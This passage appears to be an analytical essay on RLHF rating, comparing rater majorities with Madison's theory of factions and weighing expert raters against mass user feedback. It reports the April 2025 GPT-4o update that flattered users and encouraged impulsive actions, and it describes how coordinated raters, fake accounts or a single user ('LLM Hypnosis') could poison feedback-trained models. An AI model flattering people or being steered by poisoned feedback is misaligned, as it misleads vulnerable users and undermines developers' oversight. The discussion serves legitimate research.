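### Ratings without a settled opinion behind them

The argument so far depends on raters having opinions to divide over. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express an opinion. They start from 1960s survey research by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Some respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

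Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in ratings from PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. They found pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of the 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of the 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person rated two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

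They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and the response were identical, and classified 57% as ratings with no opinion behind them and 32% as opinions formed on the spot. These cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't measure what fraction of all ratings lack an opinion. PRISM's participants also saw answers side by side when scoring them, so a dull greeting may have received 100 next to worse answers and 10 next to better ones. The PluriHarms test avoids that problem, but it has only three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings. On those, 71% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 apart.

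The wording of a task can also change people's verdicts. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and others in which one group decided whether an outfit broke a dress code and another decided whether it had the features the code banned. The first group was less willing to say an outfit broke the code than the second was to say it had the banned features. So a developer who writes the instructions may create a majority that would not exist under different wording.

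When some raters have no opinion on a question, their effect on a minority that does depends on whether their choices lean one way. Suppose 20% of raters firmly prefer response A to response B and the other 80% have no view. If the 80% choose at random, they split evenly and A wins by 60 to 40. But if B is slightly longer and this leads 65% of them to choose it, B wins by 52 to 48, and raters with nothing against the minority have outvoted it.

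Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. They leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

Filtering raters for consistency could remove a group with a more permissive view and leave the strict group with a larger majority. A person who gives every request a score of 100 is perfectly consistent. If many of the requests are plainly dangerous, strict raters will cluster near the top of the scale and look consistent, while people who draw finer distinctions will have more chances to contradict themselves. The developer couldn't easily spot this effect by checking who was removed, because the raters' demographic, ideological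 and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

Raters can also be consistent without sharing a standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will be consistent, but if most raters want information, the second will be outvoted on every subject where the two qualities conflict. Clearer instructions might end that disagreement, but they wouldn't help a religious minority that already understood the question.

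### Whether the same raters keep losing

No one seems to have published a measure of how often the same raters are outvoted across different topics. The closest evidence comes from single tasks. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that about a third of the raters in one large pool agreed very little with the majority, more than one would expect if all raters were outvoted equally often. But those raters all judged whether texts were positive or negative, so the finding doesn't show whether the same people would have been outvoted on questions about religion or immigration.

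Measuring this would require the same people to judge many items on several subjects, with enough raters on each item to identify a majority. The smaller part of DICES fits well because all its raters judged all 350 conversations. For each rater, researchers could count the verdicts that differed from the majority's. If everyone had the same 30% chance of being outvoted on each conversation, raters would be outvoted about 105 times on average, and nearly all of them between 88 and 122 times. A group of raters who were each outvoted 200 times would be strong evidence that the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Researchers could then divide the conversations by subject and check whether the raters outvoted most often on one subject are also outvoted most often on the others.

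PluriHarms would allow a similar count, since nearly all of its 100 raters judged the same items in Ghafouri and colleagues' comparisons. Both datasets are about safety and harm, though, so a general habit of strictness could put the same raters in the minority on every subject. The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues uses everyday prompts, and about 5,000 people responded to each. The 21-country data are less suitable, because each person rated only about 34 comments, nearly all for the same quality. PRISM had only one rater per conversation, so it has no majorities to compare raters against.

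Unsettled opinions would make all of these counts understate how persistently the same raters lose. Suppose the same 40% of raters truly disagree with the majority on all five questions, but everyone answers a fifth of the questions by tossing a coin. Then only about 24% of raters will appear to lose all five. Asking each person some questions twice would let researchers estimate this noise and correct for it. Developers whose hired raters judge many pairs could run the same check on their own data if they record who made each judgment and show the same pairs to several people.

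## Organised groups and the difficulty of acting together

Madison counted on a large country to make it hard for an unjust majority to act together. A majority of raters can prevail without acting together, so this difficulty gives little protection against them.

### What training does for a scattered majority

Suppose 600 of 1,000 citizens want a law and need 501 signatures to get it. If only 70% of them hear about the petition, they collect 420 signatures and fail. Now suppose the same 1,000 people are raters, and only 70% of each side rate anything. The majority supplies 420 judgments and the minority 280, so the majority's share is still 60%. The reward model learns from shares, so obstacles that reduce participation equally on both sides don't change what it learns.

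The distrust that Madison expected among plotters has little effect either. A user who would be ashamed to admit disliking a religion's followers can mark down respectful answers about that religion without telling anyone. Hired raters have less privacy because their employer can review their work, but a reviewer sees only a choice between two answers and usually can't tell why the rater made it.

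Greg Weiner, in *The Ultimate Justice of the People*, argues that Madison's case also depended on time. News and letters travelled slowly in a large republic, so a passion would fade before the people who shared it could act. Training an AI system also takes time, but the delay comes after people have given their ratings. A thumbs-down clicked in anger has the same weight months later, even if the user has calmed down. A developer could ask hired raters the same question again after a week, but could not easily do this with users. Delay would also not help much against settled dislikes. According to Weiner, Madison thought factions based on passion faded quickly, and he feared those based on property more because they lasted.

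Organising matters most to minority groups, because a majority of raters can prevail without it. Madison thought ordinary voting would defeat a minority faction, but that works only if enough of the majority votes. Suppose 12,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users give usable feedback, and one in a hundred of them, or 120 people, happens to rate an answer about a certain religion. If 200 other users agree to rate answers on that subject, they supply 200 of the 320 judgments, or about 63%, although they are only one in six million users. These numbers are invented, but when participation is low, a tiny group can become a majority of the people rating a subject.

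### Whether the internet has made organising easy

Several writers think online communication has defeated this part of Madison's plan in politics as well. Rosen (2018), in *America Is Living James Madison's Nightmare*, reads Madison as believing that factions form when opinion spreads quickly and can dissolve when people have time to consider their long-term interests. Rosen argues that social media takes that time away and lets angry people who live far apart form a mob without meeting. Goldford (2021), in *The Shrinking Extended Republic*, similarly argues that television, talk radio and social media turn a large country into a "virtual" small republic, in which a demagogue can reach everyone at once.

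The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more concerned with how like-minded people affect one another once they have met. In an interview published by Harvard Law School, Sunstein said that Republicans who talk or listen to each other will probably become more extreme, as will Democrats who do the same. In the book *#Republic*, Sunstein argues that people with unlimited choice pick media and company that confirm their opinions, and end up in echo chambers. A democracy then loses the conversations between opponents that Sunstein thinks it needs.

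Only some of these arguments imply a stronger majority. A country divided into many closed online groups has more factions, and Madison thought that more factions made it harder for any one of them to become a majority. Goldford worries both that one demagogue will reach the whole nation and that audiences will split into separate worlds, but a divided audience is harder to reach with one message. Weiner cites Matthew Levendusky's finding that partisan media make committed partisans more extreme without moving the centre of public opinion. That would produce intense minorities more readily than a majority with a common passion. Like the 200 raters, an intense minority can still do harm where few other people take part.

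Weinberger (2017), in *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, replies that like-minded groups do much of the world's useful thinking. Biologists who accept evolution make progress by talking to one another, not to creationists. Judged by its links to opposing views, a climate scientists' mailing list would look as much like an echo chamber as a climate change denial forum would. Weinberger concludes that some groups are a problem because they are wrong, not because their members agree.

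Weinberger also claims that the internet makes it harder than ever to avoid opposing ideas. The evidence for this is thinner and consists mostly of general observations about search engines and social media, and a memory of the one newspaper Weinberger's parents took. A Pew survey that Weiner cites gives some support to both sides. Nearly half of consistently conservative Americans said the political posts they saw on Facebook mostly matched their own views, but slightly more than half did not.

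Madison thought that easier communication could also do good. In a 1791 essay, which Weiner discusses, he wrote that whatever helps people exchange their opinions has the same effect as shrinking the country, and that this favours liberty where the country is too large. Brutus had warned that citizens who cannot find one another cannot resist bad rulers. The political scientist Colleen Sheehan points out that electronic media have helped people resist totalitarian governments, but thinks it is too early to say whether very fast communication does more good than harm in politics. Sunstein also concedes that closed groups can help people speak up who would be intimidated in mixed company. Users whom a majority of raters keeps outvoting might benefit from such groups, since complaining together may be their best chance of being noticed.

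### What the #Keep4o campaign achieved

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Some users organised to get it back, protesting on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o after all, and it did so on 13 February.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for things like work. One user had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Lai argues that people who felt this way could not simply move to a competitor, because the companion existed only on OpenAI's service, so protest was their only remaining option.

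Lai also argues that being denied a choice turned private grief into a collective demand for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. But this difference comes mainly from 31 posts with strong words such as "forced". About half of those mentioned rights, compared with only 14.6% of the 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly. Lai formed the hypothesis while reading these posts and then tested it on the same ones, so the result needs checking on new data.

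The sample is weak evidence of how many people wanted GPT-4o back. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts. Lai included only English posts from one platform and did not remove automated accounts. A hashtag can help people find one another, which Madison expected to be difficult, but it can also make them seem more numerous than they are.

The campaign was also much larger than this sample. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts in several languages that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI retired the model in the middle of that period, so months of organising did not save it.

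Much of the protest was aimed at OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 were addressed to Altman and 60 to the company's account. OpenAI says that it brought GPT-4o back after hearing from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", customers on two of its paid plans. It does not say how they got in touch, so the hashtag may have mattered less than cancelled subscriptions or complaints to customer support.

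Paying customers could stop paying, an advantage that raters lack. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that GPT-4o returned only for subscribers. According to an OpenAI help page (2026), business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else lost it. OpenAI may have had other reasons for favouring paying customers, such as the cost of running an old model for free users. Still, this looks more like a company responding to its customers than a vote in which everyone counts equally.

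OpenAI restored GPT-4o by making an existing model available again, which required no training and no change in anyone's ratings. The campaign may have influenced later models, since OpenAI says that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI does not say whether this happened through ratings, new instructions to the model, or decisions by its designers. The changes it lists include settings that let users choose a friendlier or more enthusiastic style. A company can add such settings in response to complaints without using the complaints as training data.

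Users did not need to organise to influence the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make the model more flattering, although most of them probably had no idea they were pushing it in that direction. Four months later, an organised group put enough pressure on OpenAI's managers to win back access to a model, but it had no known effect on any reward model.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked it, because most users did not pay and could not choose it, and those who could had to select it in place of the default. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, whichever one the user had selected. Even 0.1% is a lot of people to disappoint, at 100,000 for every 100 million users.

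Most of the campaigners wanted to keep a product they liked, and OpenAI could give it to them as an option without changing anyone else's chatbot, so they were not a faction in Madison's sense. If they had pushed the default model towards their tastes through ratings, users who never asked for a warmer companion would have got one too. That could have harmed people prone to depending emotionally on a chatbot, which OpenAI said was less of a problem with GPT-5.

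### When raters gain by giving false answers

Raters who organise can also agree to give answers they don't believe. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have a reason to do this, because reward models follow Borda count, which voting theorists have long known can reward people for misreporting their preferences. A rater gains nothing by misreporting when there are only two responses, but with three or more they may gain by rating a compromise lower than they really judge it.

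Suppose the earlier pool, in which three groups judged answers about eating meat, has 100 raters. If everyone is honest, the winner is C, which sets out the arguments on each side. The 40 who like A best can lower C's win rate by choosing B over C, even though they like B least. The table gives each response's average win rate if some of the 40 do this.

| Raters who misreport | A (it is fine) | B (it is wrong) | C (both sides) | Winner |
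|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 35% | 62.5% | C |
| 30 | 52.5% | 50% | 47.5% | A |
| 40 | 52.5% | 55% | 42.5% | B |

The plan works if more than 20 and fewer than 35 of the 40 take part. If too few join in, C still wins despite their false ratings. If too many do, the answer they like least wins. The group therefore needs a good estimate of how everyone else will rate, and some of its own members have to stay out of the plan. Raters also rarely see the same response twice, so they would have to apply the plan to every answer of a certain kind. Unlike honest raters, who can prevail without knowing about one another, these raters have to coordinate, and so they face Madison's difficulty of acting together.

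A failed plan can do as much damage as a successful one. Whether A or B wins, it beats the only answer that nobody ranked last. If the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak, training may remove that answer almost completely.

Exaggeration needs no planning. Suppose five raters tell a developer how long they would like answers to be: 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 words. If the developer uses the average, answers will be 230 words long. The last rater can raise the average to 400 by claiming to want 1,250 words. If the developer uses the median, or middle value, this exaggeration has no effect, because the median is 200 words whether the last rater asks for 400 or 1,250.

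The median's drawback is that it ignores real strength of feeling along with exaggeration. In the college adviser example, the median student is one of the 80% who would rather not read about the Pell Grant. If every student honestly scored a paragraph about it, an average could reflect how much it mattered to the minority, but the median would leave it out however much they needed it.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off for AI training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They showed that existing methods, including some designed for raters with different values, do not make honesty a rater's best strategy, and that in the worst case a single dishonest rater can do unlimited damage to average welfare. They also proved that any method that always makes honesty the best strategy does k times worse, in the worst case, than the best possible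 system, where k is the number of raters. With 1,000 raters, such a method guarantees only a thousandth of the available benefit.

That is a worst case, and the same paper proposes a method that does better by accepting a small remaining incentive to lie. The method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median of the estimates, and is cautious where there is little data. As raters and ratings increase, the result approaches the best possible one, provided that the ratings cover the right kinds of response. Larger numbers therefore help, but the developer has to know who made each judgment and needs many judgments from each person. This suits hired raters much better than users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down once a month.

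Another way economists encourage honesty is to charge each person for the loss their answer causes everyone else. A person then gains nothing by exaggerating, because a bigger effect on the result means a bigger charge. A chatbot company seems unlikely to charge users for a thumbs-down, and if it did, people with more money would find it easier to get their way.

### Organised votes on public rankings

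Public rankings of AI models give some idea of how few votes an organised group might need. The best-known one, Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to choose between answers from two unnamed models. It turns their choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, much as a reward model does. In 2025, when the site had collected more than a million votes, two research teams tested how well it would withstand organised voting. One found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank, and the other found that about a thousand could change the ranking.

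Both teams used recorded votes or simulations, so they did not show that anyone had manipulated the live ranking, and the site's operators have since added defences. But the result fits the example of the 200 raters. Models ranked close together may have almost equal scores, so a small number of votes can change their order, and the total number of votes makes the ranking look safer than it is. A developer's feedback data may likewise be most vulnerable on subjects that few users rate.

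A ranking is easier to study than a training set because it is public and changes soon after people vote. A group that tried to influence a chatbot through ratings might wait months for the next model and could not easily tell whether its ratings had made a difference. That uncertainty may discourage people from trying.

### One person with many accounts

Madison's argument assumes that each vote comes from a different person, which is often untrue online. In January 2018, Twitter said it had found 3,814 accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posed as ordinary Americans around the 2016 election. People who saw those accounts agreeing with one another could easily have mistaken one organisation's work for a popular movement.

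An American government consultation is an even clearer example, because officials were asking for the public's judgment. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, and a 19-year-old college student submitted about 7.7 million opposing it. The totals were therefore almost useless as a measure of public opinion.

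Fake accounts are the extreme case of correlated raters. If one person controls 1,000 accounts and rates the same way with all of them, the correlation between the accounts' ratings is 1, so the effective number of raters is 1, although an ordinary count would record 1,000.

Fake accounts also remove the distrust between plotters that Madison relied on, because one person with 300 accounts has no accomplices who could expose the plan. The plotter's remaining risk is that the company will detect the accounts, for instance because they were all created on the same day. Companies that hire raters can check identity documents and pay each person only once, which makes large numbers of fake raters expensive. A company that offers a free chatbot usually knows much less about its users.

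### Whether an organised group has changed a model through its feedback buttons

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an organised group changing a deployed model through its feedback buttons. The closest precedent is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016 that learned from conversations on Twitter. Within a day, users had led it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack by a small group. Some of the worst messages appeared because people told Tay to repeat their words, which is much simpler than changing a model's training. Still, a minority of Tay's users could do this by being more determined than the rest.

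In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that if a model learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a single user could change its later answers to all users and plant false facts. The researchers ran the training themselves, whereas a large company probably mixes user feedback with many other signals and removes suspicious accounts, so the same attempt might fail against a commercial chatbot.

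The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Outsiders cannot see the ratings, and a company that found a campaign in its data would have little reason to announce it. A successful campaign might also look like a real change in raters' tastes, especially if its members used their ordinary accounts and rated other things as well.

Developers can look for sudden bursts of similar ratings on one subject, but these can have an innocent cause. Suppose a chatbot starts telling insulting jokes about a small religion, and the religion's clergy ask members to rate the jokes down. Hundreds of people who have never rated anything before will click the same button in the same week. They are acting together to defend themselves, which Brutus feared citizens of a large republic could not do, but their ratings would look much like those of a group trying to silence respectful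 answers about someone else's religion. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to read the answers and judge who was being wronged.

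## Expert raters compared with mass user feedback

Madison hoped that elected representatives would refine the public's views, partly because a chosen body would be less likely to sacrifice the country's interest to "temporary or partial considerations". By this he meant passing moods and the advantage of a single group. Ratings can reflect both, since a user may enjoy a flattering answer and later regret following it, and most raters may prefer answers that suit only people like themselves.

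Several kinds of people could refine raw ratings, though users elect none of them. Developers pay specialists to judge answers, ask staff to test a model before release, have other staff write rules for its behaviour, and sometimes recruit ordinary people to comment on those rules.

### How a rater's role changes the work

Coyne argues that a developer should choose, check and combine raters differently depending on whether they extend its judgment, supply evidence or hold authority. Evidence has two rows in the table because a developer may want to learn either a fact or what the public thinks.

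| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | What to do when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People likely to judge as the developer would | Compare their answers with the developer's | Treat the disagreement as error and keep one verdict |
| Supply evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether they agree with one another | Usually keep one verdict |
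| Supply evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Do not expect agreement | Record the percentages |
| Hold authority as representatives | A random, representative sample | Do not expect agreement | Decide what would be fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a joke about a religion offensive, and the developer thinks it harmless. If the raters' job is to extend the developer's judgment, those 60 made a mistake, and the developer can overrule or replace them. If their job is to show what the public thinks, the finding is that 60% called the joke offensive, and recording only "offensive" would misstate it. If they hold authority, the developer has to act on their decision despite disagreeing with it.

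Coyne says one reason the losing 40 might accept a majority's decision is that they will have chances to win votes on other issues. That reason doesn't apply to raters who lose on every subject.

Some of these roles conflict. Coyne argues that raters need independence to hold authority, and that they lose it if the developer picks them for agreeing with it, coaches them with worked examples and overrules them when they disagree. Evidence and authority combine more easily. People can accept a jury's verdict both because the jurors are likely to be right and because they were chosen by lottery.

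A developer could also claim that its raters speak for the public while it continues to select and overrule them. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make responsibility for harmful answers seem to shift from the company to its raters. This roughly parallels Madison's warning about representatives who win votes and then betray the people, except that here the developer would betray them.

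OpenAI avoided that charge with InstructGPT in 2022 by stating openly that its raters were there to extend its researchers' preferences. To choose about 40 contractors, it checked whether applicants flagged the same sensitive text as the researchers did and ranked responses in the same order. It also scored applicants' answers to sensitive prompts and asked which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Coyne finds the last question out of place because it concerns knowledge that the researchers might lack, while the rest of the screening favoured applicants who agreed with them.

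Raters then had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions did not make clear by whose standard. Coyne suspects that with such wording, some raters follow company policy, others their own conscience and others their community's norms. The InstructGPT paper reported that the screened raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and an unscreened second group about 77% of the time. The comparison is loose because the second group produced no training data, but screening did not obviously make raters agree more.

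### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April described "subtle changes to the way it responds" and a more proactive model, but did not mention that the company had changed how it used people's ratings.

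The update combined OpenAI's work on the model's use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. These users seemed to like it. Staff who knew the Model Spec well also had long conversations with the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". None of them specifically reported flattery, though some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so its managers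 had to choose between favourable user data and a vague unease among experts, and they went with the user data.

The released model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the decision to release the model as "the wrong call".

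OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. An invented example shows how small a change might be enough. Suppose a candid answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0.4 on a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 1.5 and 0.8. If the two signals count equally, the candid answer wins by 2.4 to 2.3. If the user signal counts double, the flattering answer wins by 3.1 to 2.8. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and λ is 0.1, doubling that weight cuts the share of candid answers from 73% to 5%, although nobody's ratings have changed.

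Madison expected trickery to work less well on a large electorate. A chatbot's flattery still works on a large pool of users because the model can agree with each person separately and in private. Voters would soon catch a politician who promised them opposite things, but a chatbot can praise two users with opposite opinions for their insight without either learning what it told the other. A larger A/B test would not have helped, since it would have measured the same short-lived pleasure more precisely.

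The harm probably fell unevenly. Too much praise does most people little harm, but someone in a mental health crisis may act on it. When the developer counts clicks, a small benefit to many users can outweigh a serious loss to a few, as with the college adviser.

The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs data than it may seem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that removed only the thumbs signal. Its early assessment is that each change "may have played a part", and it also says that memory made flattery worse in some cases. The same clicks might have caused no trouble if they had been weighted differently. OpenAI still says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

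One success does not prove that expert testers are reliable. They had a hunch but did not identify the problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If some testers disliked every update, managers could learn nothing from their unease about this one. Ordinary users also helped expose the fault, since their feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend. People who had used the model for a few days could notice a pattern that single clicks had not revealed.

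OpenAI responded by giving its experts more power. It promised to block releases over problems of behaviour or personality, even based on testers' impressions and even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It still follows users' preferences on other matters. In January 2026, it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer because users preferred faster replies. This question is much safer to settle by popularity because users who disagree can choose a longer setting.

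### From general raters to specialists

Developers have also been moving some of their paid work from general raters to specialists. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 workers who helped train its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). In an email quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, xAI told them it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors. The company said it would immediately increase its team of specialists tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that xAI paused specialist hiring less than a year later, so it may not have reached that target.

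凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who teach AI systems to do their own jobs, explains the shift. Training on general raters' scores had produced chatbots that were good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for much real work. Software was an exception because a computer can check whether a program runs. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work in their field looks like. Mercor, which recruits these professionals, says about 30,000 work on its platform each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers.

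One of these workers, whom the article calls Katya, had been a journalist and then a marketing writer before AI took over much of that work. In her first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Nobody told them which company's model they were training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She then judged chatbot conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians or Vietnamese practising English. She checked whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

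A rater who writes a criterion may affect every answer that an AI grader later checks against it, while a rater who compares two answers affects only that comparison. Each specialist therefore has more influence than a general rater, so it matters more who the specialists are. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Their occupations differ, but nearly all probably have more education than the average user. A writer in Katya's position may also know little about which tone suits a learner in Vietnam. Madison worried that a representative with too many constituents would be "too little acquainted" with their circumstances, and these raters have not met the users they represent.

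The move to specialists is incomplete. Anthropic's July 2026 system card still described hiring crowd workers to choose between responses. Most of the new specialist work concerns whether a task has been done well, and it matters less for questions about religion or immigration, where no profession can claim to know the right answer.

Experts disagree even within their own subject. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote criteria for good answers, and physicians then judged whether particular answers met them. Two physicians gave the same verdict roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of question. If a share p of physicians would give the more common verdict, two of them chosen at random agree with probability

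p² + (1 − p)²

If p is the same for every answer, 55% agreement means about 66% of physicians are in the majority, and 75% agreement means about 85% are. A developer that asked only one physician would get the less common verdict between 15% and 34% of the time. Some of this disagreement may not be about medicine, since two doctors may agree on a diagnosis and still differ about whether an answer urged the patient firmly enough to go to hospital.

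### Rules written by company staff

Company staff can also refine the public's judgments by writing rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Coyne argues that a word like "harmful" in raters' instructions is too general to convey much of the developer's view, but that the principles in a constitution are specific enough. Writing these principles therefore extends the developer's judgment.

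A written rule can protect a minority from the majority's tastes, which a large rater pool cannot do. The Model Spec has a section against hateful content directed at protected groups. If staff enforce it, the model should refuse to write a cruel joke about a small religion even if 90% of users would enjoy it. OpenAI also describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve, whereas outsiders cannot inspect a reward model to find out whose tastes shaped it.

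OpenAI could withdraw this protection, because its staff can revise the Model Spec whenever they choose. By contrast, all thirteen American states elected conventions to debate the Constitution between 1787 and 1790, and amending it afterwards required far more than a simple majority. The Model Spec's release notes list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. Several strengthened rules about vulnerable people, including teenagers and users who show signs of delusion or mania, but only the company's judgment and outside pressure prevent a later update from weakening those rules.

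### Asking the public about the rules

Developers have tried to involve the public in this work. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, who all had to read English. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, participants ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. Most of the responses came from a procedure designed to cover a range of opinions, which reduces the risk that nobody sees an answer they would want. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses using the Model Spec and compared its rankings with the participants' rankings.

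On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, so the agreement may come partly from that data and not only from the Spec.

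An average of 80% also doesn't show whether a minority disagrees much more than everyone else. The average would be 80% if every participant agreed with the Spec 80% of the time, or if 80% of participants agreed with it 95% of the time and the other 20% agreed only 20% of the time (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%). OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, so a complaint from a small group was unlikely to become a proposed change. It left disagreement among participants to future research.

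Staff decided what to do with the proposals, and OpenAI says it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed persuasive political content for a general audience if it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new wording clarifies that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party.

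OpenAI turned down a more consequential request, for political content tailored to particular audiences. Many participants favoured allowing it, but the company feared that people would use it to target individuals on a huge scale. Participants had judged one answer at a time, and someone who sees no harm in one tailored leaflet may not have considered the effect of ten million. Madison wanted representatives to correct public opinion in this way, but he also expected voters to be able to replace representatives whose corrections they disliked. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals or let them vote on them.

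The public's influence since then has been hard to see. OpenAI's release notes for September 2025 mention "several other improvements based on public input", alongside larger changes that came from staff. The notes for the next three Spec updates do not mention public input.

The same participants supplied the material for a later project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the criteria people used to judge responses to 986 prompts. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10 and could add their own. These ratings record how much people care, which pairwise comparisons mostly fail to do. If 20% of students rate "mentions the Pell Grant" at 10 and the other 80% rate it at −1, the average is +1.2. The criterion therefore counts in favour of an answer that mentions the grant, even though that answer would lose a pairwise comparison by 80 to 20. But anyone can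 exaggerate how much they care by writing 10.

Hitzig and colleagues produced two versions of the dataset: a full one that keeps conflicting criteria, and a core one that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes one participant's request for relevant Islamic context and another criterion that the model avoid moral or religious commentary. The core version leaves out both, and its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

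Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses. A given person preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. Any single list of criteria, even one the public wrote, leaves out much of what an individual wants. Only about 17 people contributed to each prompt, so a group that makes up 1% of the participants would have had no member present for about 84% of prompts. The researchers offer the dataset for research and do not say that OpenAI trained any product on it.

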